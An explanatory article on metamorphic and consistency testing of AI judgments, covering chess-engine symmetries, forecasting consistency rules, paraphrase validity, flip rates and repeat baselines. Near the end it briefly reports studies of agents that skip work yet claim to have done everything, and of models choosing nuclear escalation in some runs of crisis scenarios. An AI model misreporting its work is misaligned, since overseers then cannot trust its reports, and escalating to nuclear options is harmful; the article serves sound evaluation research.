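# Testing whether AI judgments stay the same under irrelevant changes

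## Testing a judgment when no one knows the right answer

Metamorphic testing can find mistakes in a computer system when nobody knows the correct output. A tester runs the system on one input, changes the input in a way that should leave the right answer the same or move it in a known direction, then runs the system again and compares the two outputs. Software engineers developed the method in the 1990s for ordinary programs such as route finders and equation solvers. Researchers now use it on chess engines, language models and systems that predict or decide legal cases, all of which produce judgments that are hard to mark right or wrong.

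Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, scores a position in pawns. A positive number means that White stands better, and a negative number means that Black does. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) includes a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games that Stockfish 15 scored at +0.66, a slight edge for White. When the colours were swapped, the engine scored the position at −2.17, a decisive advantage for Black. Both scores came from a search 20 half-moves deep.

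The twin is the original position with the board flipped so that White's home row becomes Black's, the colour of every piece swapped, and the move given to the other player. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also swaps the two sides' rights to castle and to capture a pawn en passant. Black can then do in the twin whatever White could do in the original. The rules of chess favour neither colour, so an engine that scores the original at +0.66 should score the twin at −0.66.

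A beginner who knows only the rules can therefore see that the two scores cannot both be right, and can calculate a minimum size for the error. If the correct score for the original is v, the correct score for the twin is −v, and the engine's two errors are the distances from v to 0.66 and from v to 2.17. Those distances add up to at least 1.51, so at least one of the scores is off by at least 0.75 of a pawn. The beginner cannot tell which one, because that would require knowing v, which nobody does.

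### When there is nothing to check against

Most testing compares an output with a known answer. Engineers call the source of that answer a test oracle. It can be a table of published values, a written specification, a second program or an expert. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues define the oracle problem as a situation in which no oracle exists or using one takes too many resources.

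Martin and colleagues point out that even top chess players are much weaker than the engines and rely on them for evaluations, so they can hardly act as testers who know the expected result. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) observe in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that winning games measures an engine's overall performance, not whether a single evaluation or move is correct. Forecasts can be checked against the outcome, but only when it is too late to help. Legal judgments can be even harder to check. If a court jails a suspect because a model predicts another crime, nobody will ever learn whether the suspect would have committed it, and people may disagree about the right decision even when they agree on every fact.

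The problem is older than machine learning. Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable programs" in 1982, and *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) built on that work. Testers were discarding tests that exposed no errors, and the paper proposed keeping them and deriving new tests from them. The tester assumes that the program is still faulty even though its output looks fine, considers which mistakes programs of this sort usually contain, and constructs a new input that would reveal such a mistake. The method is called "metamorphic" because the new tests evolve from the old ones.

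One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. For a large network, checking that a route is the shortest is about as hard as finding it. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B equals the shortest distance from B to A, so the tester can run the program both ways and check that the distances match, even if the routes differ.

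The method can catch faults even when an oracle is available. In another example, a program solved three equations in three unknowns and returned (0, 0, 1/3), which can be confirmed by substituting the numbers back into the equations. Chen and colleagues then swapped the second and third equations, which cannot change the solution, and the program reported that no solution existed. It had a mistake in how it chose which equation to work from, but the mistake did not affect the result in the original order, so checking the first answer would not have revealed it.

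They also meant the method for programs already in use, which produce so many outputs that nobody verifies them. For this use, they required that building a new test and checking its result take less time than running the program itself.

### The sine example

Suppose a program computes the sine of a number to 100 significant figures, and a tester who has no table of such values wants to check it. The tester enters x = 1.234 and gets a long string of digits. Trigonometry supplies an identity that holds for every x:

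sin(π − x) = sin x

So the tester runs the program again on π − 1.234, which is about 1.9076. Here 1.234 is the source input, π − 1.234 is the follow-up input, and the identity is the metamorphic relation, the rule for how the two correct outputs must be related. The outputs should agree except perhaps in the last few digits, because the tester has to round π. If they differ at the fortieth digit, the program has made a mistake, and the tester has found it without knowing the sine of either number.

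### The general form

Fluri and colleagues state the idea in a way that covers sines, chess positions and court cases alike. Take some inputs x₁, …, xₙ with true answers y₁, …, yₙ, which exist but which nobody knows. Find a relation P among the inputs and a relation Q among the answers, both simple enough for a person to check, such that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

The tester then runs the system f on the same inputs. If P holds among the inputs but Q fails among the outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), the outputs violate the rule. In the sine example, P is "x₂ = π − x₁" and Q is "y₁ = y₂".

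An invariance test is the special case in which P says that one input is a transformed copy of the other, x₂ = T(x₁), and Q says that the answers are equal. The system passes if

f(x) = f(Tx)

or, in practice, if the two outputs differ by no more than some tolerance. The colour swap fits this form once the scores are in the right units. Stockfish's scores above are from White's side, so a correct engine flips the sign. Leela Chess Zero, the main engine that Fluri and colleagues tested, scores from the side of whoever is to move, and then the two numbers should simply be the same. Hu and colleagues warn that mixing up the two conventions is a common error, and it would make a perfectly consistent engine look broken.

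In a directional test the correct output has to move a known way, or at least must not move the opposite way. Forecasts of the men's 100-metre world record for 2028, 2032 and 2036 may stay level or fall, but they may not rise, because a record never gets slower. A longer criminal record should not turn a refusal of bail into a grant. Martin and colleagues describe a chess version: replace a player's rook with a queen, and that player's evaluation should not get worse. (This one is not quite airtight. A queen can leave the opponent with no legal move and no check, which is a draw, where a rook would have won.)

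Nothing limits the form to pairs. Bayes' rule ties together four forecasts about two events A and B:

Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A)

Suppose a model gives A a chance of 50%, B a chance of 40%, A given B 80%, and B given A 90%. Each number looks reasonable on its own. But the chance that A and B are both true is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 when calculated from B, and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 when calculated from A. These results should be equal, so at least one of the four numbers has to change.

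### What a violation proves, and what agreement proves

A violation means that at least one output is wrong. P holds among the inputs, so Q holds among the true answers. If every output were correct, Q would also hold among the outputs, but the tester has seen it fail.

If an irrelevant change leads a system to give a different answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but the test doesn't show which, and both may be. If the system can only answer yes or no, exactly one is wrong, so we can calculate a minimum error rate without knowing any of the correct answers. For example, if a bail model changes its decision on 20% of such pairs, half of the decisions in those pairs are wrong, so at least 10% of all its decisions in the test are wrong.

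This reasoning holds only if P implies Q. If the change did matter, the violation is a false alarm and gives no information about the system.

A wrong output is not necessarily a fault that needs repair. Martin and colleagues traced most of the discrepancies they saw in Stockfish to the order in which the engine examines legal moves, and they concluded that this is a feature of how engines search, not a bug. That is a fair point for a maintainer deciding what to fix, but a player looking at +0.66 and −2.17 still has at least one misleading number.

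A program's outputs can agree with each other even when they are wrong. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the function under test, so every correct program has the property, but many incorrect programs may have it too. For example, a correct program for sin x gives the same output for x and π − x, but so does a program that mistakenly computes 2 sin x or x(π − x), or one that always prints 0.

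Adding more relations catches more wrong programs, but not all of them. The rule sin(−x) = −sin x exposes x(π − x), and the rule that sin²x and sin²(π/2 − x) sum to 1 exposes the other two programs. But a program that returns −sin x satisfies all three relations, even though it gets the sign of every answer backwards.

Two matching outputs don't prove that either is correct, because both can be wrong. They may still count as evidence if the program's likely mistakes would have broken the relation, which is why Chen and colleagues wanted testers to design each new input around a suspected fault. A long run of passes also doesn't prove that the system obeys the relation on every input. Fluri and colleagues note that one counterexample is enough to refute consistency, but proving it over all inputs is hard for most properties.

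### From software to language models

This kind of testing is best known in language processing through CheckList, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Tongshuang Wu, Carlos Guestrin and Sameer Singh published in 2020. One of its three test types, the "minimum functionality test", needs an oracle because it uses short examples to which the tester already knows the answer. The other two compare a model's predictions with each other, so they can run on unlabelled text. An "invariance test" changes a text in a way that should not affect the prediction. A complaint about an airline, for instance, should get the same sentiment score whether the flight went to Chicago or Dallas. A "directional expectation test" changes the text in a way that should move the prediction in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding an insult to the end of the complaint should not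 make the sentiment score more positive.

Fluri and colleagues applied the approach to questions whose answers could not be known yet. In 2023 they gave forecasting questions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and scored each violation of a consistency rule from 0 to 1, counting anything above 0.2 as strong. The probabilities of a question and its negation must sum to one, and GPT-4 strongly violated this rule on 10.9% of 175 pairs. It also produced strong violations on 16.0% of 50 questions about quantities that can only rise or only fall with time, and on 58.8% of 51 sets of four questions linked by Bayes' rule.

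GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker model in the same experiment, did far worse on negation, at 52.6%, but only somewhat worse on Bayes' rule, at 68.6%. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that more complex rules could keep exposing failures after models have learned to satisfy the simple ones. The evidence for this is limited, since it comes from 51 sets of questions and two models that are now old. Hu and colleagues have since tested six newer language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the board symmetries of chess.

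The people most drawn to this work expect AI systems to make judgments that no human can check. If a system is better than every available expert, their answers can't be used to grade it, and waiting for the outcome may be slow, dangerous or impossible. A metamorphic test requires less knowledge from the human. A person need not know who is winning a chess position to know that swapping the colours cannot change it, or have a view on whether a defendant should get bail to know that an extra felony should not help. Fluri and colleagues present their checks as a complement to scalable oversight, the field that studies how to supervise models whose answers people cannot easily verify. Much of that field looks for ways to get answers from a capable model that people can be confident are correct, whereas consistency checks are used to find answers that people can be confident are incorrect.

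Fluri and colleagues included forecasting and bail decisions because, at the time of their study, few systems outside games were better than people at any task the researchers could test. The method is useful when answers are hard to verify, even if the system is mediocre. It also needs a rule that a person can trust, and such rules are harder to find outside chess and trigonometry. For their rewording tests, Fluri and colleagues had a language model write the paraphrases and then checked them by hand, but they acknowledged that some pairs might still plausibly describe different events.

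## Choosing changes that should not matter

A difference between two answers proves a mistake only if the change to the input really was irrelevant. A tester can look for such a change in four steps:

1. Write down the question that the system is answering.
2. List everything that could bear on the right answer.
3. Propose a change to something that is not on the list.
4. Compare the two inputs and make sure that the change has not altered anything on the list by accident.

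Suppose a model grades whether replies from a library's enquiry desk are accurate. The grade should depend only on the library's real opening hours, the day the visitor asked about and what the reply states. Tone should not matter, so if the tester changes "We close at six on Fridays" to "We close at six on Fridays, obviously", the grade should stay the same. The tester also needs to check that a change in tone has not changed the meaning. Many readers would hear "Oh sure, we close at six on Fridays" as sarcasm and conclude that the library does not close at six.

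If the model grades politeness instead, tone should affect the grade more than anything else, so the same pair of replies can't be used as an invariance test. It can still be used as a directional test, because adding "obviously" should not raise the politeness grade.

The list covers what the right answer depends on, which may differ from what the system responds to. A grader that marks a reply as less accurate because it is ruder is making the kind of mistake the tester is looking for. Drawing up the list can be the hard part, and in law people disagree about what belongs on it.

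Published tests contain many changes that are irrelevant to one question but relevant to another. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, give the pair "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" and "I watched the movie at cinema, it was nice". Both are positive reviews, so a sentiment model should rate them the same, but a model asked where the speaker watched the film should give different answers.

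Whether a change should matter also depends on the form of the answer. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) point out in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* that changing "great" to "superb" in a film review may rightly raise a sentiment score. If the model could only answer "positive" or "negative", the same substitution should not change its answer.

### Exact changes: the symmetries of chess

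The value of a chess position depends only on where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, which special moves are still available and a counter used for draws. A tester can therefore prove that a change is irrelevant by showing that it only relabels the game. Every legal move in the original position must have a counterpart in the altered one, and vice versa, with checkmates matching checkmates and draws matching draws.

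A chess position shows when this works. Each square has a letter, a to h from White's left to right, and a number, 1 to 8 from White's side to Black's. The White king is on a1, a White pawn is on e7 and the Black king is on e6, with White to move. White pushes the pawn to e8, where it becomes a queen. The Black king is two squares away and cannot capture it, so White wins.

| Position | White king | Black king | Pawn | To move | Result with best play |
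|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a1 | e6 | White, e7 | White | White wins |
| Colour swap | e3 | a8 | Black, e2 | Black | Black wins |
| Left-right reflection | h1 | d6 | White, d7 | White | White wins |
| Half-turn, colours kept | h8 | d3 | White, d2 | White | Draw |

The colour swap is valid for every legal position. White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down, so the swap flips the board top to bottom before exchanging the colours. A White pawn one step from promotion becomes a Black pawn one step from promotion. Each piece stays on its file (column), so a White king that can castle from e1 becomes a Black king that can castle from e8. The side to move must also switch. If White were still to move in the swapped position, the White king on e3 would take the pawn on e2, and the game would be a draw, with only the two kings left.

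Left-right reflection preserves the direction in which pawns move, but it does not preserve castling, in which the king jumps two squares towards a rook. The rules allow castling only from the e-file, and reflection moves a king from e1 to d1. A castling move that is legal in the original position is therefore illegal in the reflected one. The relation holds exactly only when neither side has castling rights, as in the example.

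Rotating the board by half a turn without changing the colours fails in the example because of the pawn. The pawn was one step from promotion on e7, but rotation puts it on d2, back on its starting rank, with the Black king directly in front of it. White's king is on h8, too far away to help. Whatever White plays, Black takes the pawn and draws. If we replace the pawn with a White rook on b7, the rotation works. The rook goes to g2, where it moves equally well in all four directions, and White wins both positions. Rotation therefore needs a board with no pawns and no castling rights, since rotation moves the kings off their home squares.

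Hu and colleagues describe these changes as groups, which shows how they combine. Reflecting a position left to right and then swapping its colours produces a half-turn with the colours exchanged. This combined change is valid even with pawns, provided neither side can castle. Applied to the example, it gives a Black pawn on d2 with Black to move, and Black wins. Without pawns or castling rights, quarter-turns, diagonal reflections and a plain exchange of colours are also valid. There are eight ways to turn or reflect a board, each with the colours kept or exchanged, so one position can yield up to fifteen follow-up inputs.

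Other chess relations follow from how the game is played. If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change who is winning, so the evaluation should be the same before and after. Fluri and colleagues also test whether an engine's evaluation stays about the same after the move it recommends. Even a good engine will shift slightly, because its evaluations become more certain as fewer moves remain. They estimate this shift at around 1/N with N half-moves left to play. A large shift means that either an evaluation or the recommendation was wrong.

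If a change must make exactly no difference, a tester can use only certain positions. Boards without pawns are rare in master games, so Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 of them at random, and Hu and colleagues removed the pawns from positions reached by random moves. A system that fails on such a board may fail partly because the position is unusual.

### Rewording a question

For yes-or-no forecasting questions, testers can check a paraphrase against a fairly precise definition of equivalence. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) deals with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and where different platforms word the same event differently. It treats each question as a function that assigns yes or no to every possible outcome. Two questions are equivalent if they resolve the same way in every outcome. A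 tester who doubts a paraphrase can therefore look for a possible outcome in which one version resolves yes and the other no.

One of Fluri and colleagues' forecasting questions is whether armed conflicts between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050. One alternative wording is whether "a minimum of 100 lives" will be lost in armed hostilities between the two countries before 2050. This is a valid paraphrase because it is hard to think of a future in which the answers differ.

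Another version of the question uses the phrase "no less than 100 casualties", which in military usage includes the wounded. If a naval clash killed 20 people and wounded 90, and nothing else happened before 2050, the question about deaths would resolve no and the one about casualties yes. A forecaster that gives the casualties question a higher probability may be reading carefully, but an invariance test would count the difference as an error.

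A paraphrase that changes a question's meaning can often still be used to test which of the two forecasts should be higher. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) requires equal forecasts for two questions P and Q only if each implies the other. If P implies Q but not the reverse, the forecast for P must be no higher than the forecast for Q. For example, if at least a hundred people die, there are at least a hundred casualties, so a model that rates the deaths as likelier than the casualties has made a mistake.

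Deadlines can also make supposed paraphrases differ in meaning. Fluri and colleagues treat two questions about banana exports as paraphrases, though one asks whether something will happen "by 2035" and the other "before 2035". Most people would read these alike, but someone who takes "by 2035" to include 2035 would allow an extra year. Prediction markets attach exact cut-off times and resolution rules to their questions to avoid this ambiguity, and a tester can do the same by copying one set of rules into both versions.

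Rewording can be as safe as a chess symmetry if both versions come from the same structured record. Hu and colleagues gave language models each chess position twice, once in the one-line code that chess programs use and once in English. A template wrote the English from the code, listing the square of every piece, the side to move and all the other details, so a different evaluation could not come from a difference in content. Few real questions start out as structured records, though, so somebody has to write the new wording.

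A language model now usually writes the paraphrases, and sometimes it is the model under test. GPT-4 wrote paraphrases for tests of GPT-4, for example. Fluri and colleagues argue that this makes the test too easy, if anything, because a model may do better on text that resembles its own output. If they are right, passing the test is slightly weaker evidence of consistency, but any violation it finds still counts.

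### The catalogue of language relations

To find out which changes people had already tried, Cho and colleagues went through 1,024 papers and kept the 44 that tested language systems with clearly stated relations. The earliest dates from 2018. They extracted 191 different relations for 24 tasks, including translation, summarising and detecting fake news. Most are invariance tests, in which the answer should stay the same after a change such as swapping two characters, replacing a word with a synonym, shuffling the sentences, or translating the text into another language and back. In the next most common group, the answer should change, for example after the tester adds a negation.

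The catalogue shows that whether a change should matter depends on the task. Capitalising a passage should not change the answer to a question about it. In sentiment scoring, though, putting the nouns and adjectives in capitals should make the score stronger, because writers use capitals for emphasis.

The same researchers then built a testing tool, which *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes. Ordinary code makes the simple changes to the input, such as typing errors, and a language model makes the complicated ones, such as paraphrases. In one example, GPT-4o was given a text saying that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and was asked which features glaciers form. The model had to answer from the text alone, so it was right to answer "unknown". After the tool inserted some extra spaces, the model answered "cirque".

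LLMORPH implements 36 of the 191 relations. Cho and colleagues used these 36 to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Nous Hermes 2, all now old models, on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and identifying how two things in a text are related. The average failure rate across 561,267 tests was 18%. The models failed 17% of the tests that paraphrased the input, 20% of those that misspelled a word, and 11% of those that added an irrelevant sentence at the end.

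Failure rates for single relations ranged from almost 0% to 80%. The 80% came from a relation that requires the answer to change, so it is not an invariance test. If a model's answer is that A is the parent of B, swapping the two names should produce the opposite relationship, but it usually did not.

These rates cover all broken relations, including some that were false alarms. Three of the researchers checked a sample of violations by hand (967 according to the study's main text, 937 according to its introduction) and judged 62% of them to be real faults, which leaves about 38% as false alarms. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% across individual combinations of relation and task.

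The sample does not support multiplying 18% by 62% to conclude that the models really failed about 11% of the tests. The researchers drew three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with a handful of violations counted as much as one with thousands.

They explain the false alarms by first drawing a comparison with ordinary software. A program can test the relation x² = (−x)² exactly, because it can turn x into −x and check whether two numbers are equal without error. "Replace a word with a synonym" is more of a guideline, which a program can carry out in many ways, some of them bad. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that did too much or too little. For example, the tool misspelled the question "What is the capital of Chile?" so that it asked for the "apitpul" of Chile, which a reader might not recognise.

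The other main cause was the way outputs were compared. LLMORPH uses a small language model to measure how similar two free-form answers are, and it sometimes treated "unknown" and a longer sentence with the same meaning as different answers. Some questions also have several right answers. For example, a model can correctly describe Charles II's relation to Charles I as "son" once and "successor" the next time. These problems hardly arose when the model chose from a few fixed labels, which is a good reason to test with fixed labels where the task allows it.

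Repeating a test does not separate false alarms from real faults. Cho and colleagues repeated every failed test nine more times. Among the violations they had examined by hand, 46% of those caused by a bad change to the input recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. This makes sense because, if the change altered the question, a good model will answer the original and changed versions differently in every run.

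Earlier studies of language software reported false-alarm rates from 0% to 57%. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, concludes that large language models make the problem neither worse nor better. That seems right, since the ambiguity is in the language rather than the system under test.

### Checking that the right answer stays the same

A proof from the rules is the best check where one exists. It costs nothing per test and excludes every bad pair, as long as the tester checks that the proof's conditions hold, such as the absence of castling rights. Such proofs are rare outside games and mathematics, so the tester usually has to rely on another check.

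A second system that is much better at the task than the system under test can help check that a change should not matter. Hu and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish this way. They kept a reflected or rotated pair of positions only if Stockfish, searching ten half-moves deep, scored the two within 80 centipawns (0.8 of a pawn) of each other and gave them nearly equal chances of winning. They needed this check because many of their pairs did not meet the conditions for an exact symmetry. In 349 of the 500 reflected pairs and 223 of the 500 rotated pairs, the original had castling rights that the copy had lost.

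They could instead have discarded those pairs, which would have left 151 and 277. Keeping them was reasonable for their purpose, since they counted two evaluations as inconsistent only when the gap exceeded 300 centipawns, far more than Stockfish's tolerance. But at this depth the engine can score equivalent positions differently, so the filter also removes some valid pairs, and these may well be the difficult positions on which the language models would have failed too. Checking pairs with Stockfish also reintroduces the oracle that metamorphic testing was meant to avoid. The check works for language models that are far weaker than Stockfish, but nobody could use it to test Stockfish itself.

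For language, human reviewers usually judge whether a change should matter. Huang and colleagues took 500 cases that four testing techniques had reported as errors in sentiment analysis and similar tasks, and showed each case to three people with university degrees and English as their first language. The reviewers found that 44% were false alarms. One technique had changed "frustrating patchwork" to "sparkling patchwork" in a film review, on the assumption that the verdict should stay negative. The review took 150 people and cost £300, or 60p a case. At that rate, reviewing half a million cases would cost £300,000.

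Those reviewers did the task themselves, and a case counted as a false alarm if their answer differed from the expected one. This works when anyone can do the task, such as telling a good review from a bad one. When nobody knows the right answer, reviewers can only judge whether the two inputs must have the same answer. It is important to ask this rather than whether the two texts mean the same thing. In Huang and colleagues' sample, 71% of the changed texts no longer had the original meaning, but only 44% had a different right answer, so requiring the same meaning would have discarded many good tests.

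A language model can do the reviewing more cheaply, but it can miss changes in meaning if it compares only whole sentences. Most of the words are identical, so changing one hardly affects the result, and language models often represent words with opposite meanings in similar ways. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a testing technique changed "charged" to "indicted" in a question about whether to leave an iPhone plugged in after it is "100% charged". Their filter also compares the few words around each change, where the difference is obvious. The filter reduced the share of false alarms from 44% to 26%.

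Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, have a second model check whether each text follows from the other. Both directions are necessary. "The hotel was clean and quiet" implies "The hotel was clean", but not the reverse, so a check in one direction would miss a deleted detail. The score is the lower of the two probabilities:

score(x, x′) = min( Pr(x′ follows from x), Pr(x follows from x′) )

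A change qualifies if it scores above 0.08, a very low bar, and passes a separate test for natural-sounding English.

Human reviewers then judged whether 297 changed texts still had the original label. The check on meaning had accepted 189 of the texts, of which 179 (94.7%) were valid, and rejected 108, of which 66 were valid. Using the check reduced the share of invalid tests from about 18% (52 of 297) to about 5% (10 of 189), but it also discarded 27% of the valid tests, along with any mistakes they might have exposed.

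The filter also accepts some changes that a person would immediately reject. In one of Chen and Besenk's examples, the sentence "It provides a fresh perspective" in a film review is changed to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The second model gave this change a score of 0.65, well above the threshold. A sentiment model that switches from positive to negative on this pair is probably right.

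Even if only 5% of pairs are invalid, they can cause a large share of the violations, because invalid pairs are more likely than valid ones to produce different answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs are invalid and the system gives different answers on all 50. If it also gives different answers on 50 of the 950 valid pairs, half of the 100 violations are false alarms. If a better system does so on only 10 of the valid pairs, 50 of the 60 violations are false alarms. Testers therefore have to choose changes more carefully when the system is stronger.

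Fluri and colleagues mostly used relations that always hold, and accepted that they would find fewer mistakes. This is the right choice for someone who wants to claim publicly that a system is wrong, or who will act on a single violation. A developer looking for weaknesses may prefer to include relations that only usually hold, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check and a missed fault may reach users.

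A tester can get some of both by running many loosely filtered pairs and having people review only the violations. At LLMORPH's average rate, that would mean reading 180 pairs out of every 1,000. The reviewers should see the two inputs without the system's answers. Otherwise, they can easily look at a surprising answer and find a reason why the change must have mattered.

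## Scoring the results and separating failures from noise

For a system that makes decisions, such as granting or refusing bail, the simplest score is the flip rate, the share of input pairs on which the two decisions differ. A bail model that changes its decision on 80 of 1,000 pairs has a flip rate of 8%.

The flip rate counts every changed label, including corrections, so it can be high even when accuracy hardly changes. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested how language models labelled contracts with known correct labels. After a change to the prompt's output instructions, Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model, changed 15 of its 90 labels. Nine of the changes corrected a mistake, three introduced one, and three replaced one wrong label with another. The flip rate was 17%, but the number of correct labels rose by only six.

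Accuracy can stay almost the same when individual answers change, because gains and losses nearly cancel out. *Exact on Paper* (2026) tests engineering shortcuts that make language models cheaper to run. Two of them, which store some of the model's numbers in eight bits, passed the accuracy test but failed the flip test.

### Gaps and tolerances

When the system gives a number, the tester measures the gap between the two scores. Requiring a gap of exactly zero would usually be too strict, so the tester also needs a tolerance. Martin and colleagues took theirs from an earlier study of Stockfish. A pair of scores x and y, in centipawns, passes if

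|x − y| ≤ ε  or  |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) ≤ δ

The second condition exists because the same gap matters more when the scores are small. A player who is ahead by 1,000 or 1,100 centipawns is winning either way, but 50 centipawns is a slight edge and 150 is a comfortable one. With the medium settings ε = 25 and δ = 0.25, the scores 1,000 and 1,100 pass because the gap divided by their sum is 100/2,100, or about 0.05. The scores 50 and 150 fail because the same calculation gives 100/200, or 0.5. In general, if both scores favour the same side, δ = 0.25 allows the larger to be up to five thirds of the smaller.

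The first condition keeps small differences between scores near zero from counting as failures. Engine scores of +5 and −5 both mean the position is roughly level, but the ratio is 1, its highest possible value, as with any two scores of opposite sign. The pair passes because the gap is only 10.

Stockfish rated the Carlsen position at +0.66 and its colour-swapped twin at −2.17, or 66 and −217 centipawns. The colour swap should make the scores equal and opposite, so the tester reverses the sign of the second and compares 66 with 217. The gap is 151, far above 25. The ratio is 151/283, or 0.53, which is more than twice the allowed 0.25, so the pair fails.

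Forgetting to reverse the sign would have exaggerated this failure, giving a gap of 283 instead of 151, but the same mistake can also hide a failure. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Black is well ahead, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly scored the position at −450 from White's side. It also gave −450 to the colour-swapped twin, where White is well ahead. The true gap is 900 centipawns, but a tester who forgot to reverse the sign would have recorded perfect agreement.

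There is no single right tolerance, even within chess. Martin and colleagues asked four titled players how large a change in an engine's score must be to matter. Their answers ranged from about 30 centipawns in a quiet position to more than 500 in a chaotic one. The choice of tolerance also has a large effect on the failure rate. When the researchers repeated the earlier study's colour-swap test, 31% of pairs failed at ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, but only 10% failed at ε = 100 and δ = 0.5. A tester should therefore choose the tolerance before looking at the results, or report the failure rate at several tolerances.

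When many pairs lie close to the tolerance limit, the number of violations can also change noticeably with small changes in the scores. The earlier study reported four violations in one game from the 2021 world championship. Martin and colleagues found one using the same settings but a slightly different build of Stockfish, even though the scores were nearly the same.

### The repeat baseline

Stockfish running on a single processor thread gives the same position the same score every time, so any difference between the scores of a position and its altered version must come from the change. Language models can give different answers to an identical question, and a tester who doesn't know how often this happens may mistake ordinary noise for an effect of the change. The repeat baseline is how often a system's answer changes when it gets exactly the same input again.

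Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how consistently models decide hard legal cases when the prompt stays the same. They took 500 decisions by US federal appeals courts in which the three judges had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case in five paragraphs, three stating the facts and one for each side's best arguments. It also changed the names, because the models had probably seen the original opinions in training. The researchers then asked three models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times with identical text.

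Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, and at 0 the model should always pick the word it rates most likely. Even at 0, at least one of the 20 answers differed from the rest on 10.6% of the questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The o1 model, which runs only at temperature 1, was tested on 50 of the questions, and its answers varied on 14 of them (28%).

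Nobody outside the companies can say for certain why this happens, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suspect the cause is how cloud services do arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and both the order and the hardware can vary from call to call. That difference is enough to change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word.

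A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently. The cases were close enough to divide real judges, so these figures don't measure how often the models would contradict themselves on routine ones.

The figures are also higher than the flip rate from asking each question twice. A question counts as unstable whether its 20 answers split 19 to 1 or 10 to 10, but two answers picked at random disagree 10% of the time in the first case and 53% in the second. GPT-4o's 43% of unstable questions therefore corresponds to a repeat baseline, measured on pairs, of between 4% and 23%. The share of questions with at least one differing answer also grows with the number of calls per question, so these shares are comparable between studies only if both made the same number of calls per question.

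Those models are now old, but newer ones still give inconsistent grades when they repeat the same task. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded the same scientific research by AI agents four times. Astra gave the same overall grade every time to 86.5% of the submissions, and Opus did so for 57.7%. Opus was slightly more consistent than Astra on individual checklist items, but a larger share of its changes fell on items that decided whether a submission passed. If a test is about the final decision, the tester should therefore measure the baseline on that decision.

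Another recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, did better on a narrower task in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). It had to judge whether an AI agent that had skipped some of its work admitted this, failed to mention it or claimed to have done everything. It gave the same verdict in all eight runs for 91.1% of 774 cases. Agreement can be much lower on more open questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) put identical crisis scenarios to eight models five times each, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the prompts. On 11% of the prompts, a model chose not to escalate in some runs and chose nuclear options in others.

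Results also vary between identical runs in legal work. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model list the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice, with the same settings, including temperature 0. The first run produced 78 issues and the second 83. A tax lawyer matched up the two lists, and the overlap score was 78%, where 100% would mean identical lists.

The baseline depends heavily on how close the cases are. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four model graders compare pairs of answers, with 5,000 comparisons per grader and ten identical runs at temperature 0. For each comparison, the flip rate is the share of the 45 possible pairs of runs that gave different verdicts, with a change from a win to a tie counting as a flip. The average was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Gemini's flips came from only about one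 comparison in eight, where two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Close calls are more common when the two models being compared are closely matched. In one such case, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of outcomes changed on an identical rerun.

A tester has to measure the noise baseline by repeating the same inputs on the same system used in the test. A baseline from another study, or even from another model on the same questions, can't replace this. Only 24 of the 500 legal questions got inconsistent answers from all three of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's main models.

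The contract-labelling study shows why it is worth repeating the identical prompt. Jev, one of the systems tested, changed 4 of 90 labels when the prompt asked for its output differently. But it also changed 4 of 90 when the prompt stayed the same, so there is no sign that the new prompt had any effect. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 5 labels with the new prompt and between 6 and 9 on identical repeats.

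A baseline from a single repeat is unreliable. Three runs of an unchanged system differed from one another on 25 to 62 test items, depending on which two were compared. When the researchers treated one run as the output of a modified system and compared it with the other two, it failed the flip test because those two happened to be the pair that agreed most. *Exact on Paper* recommends at least three runs.

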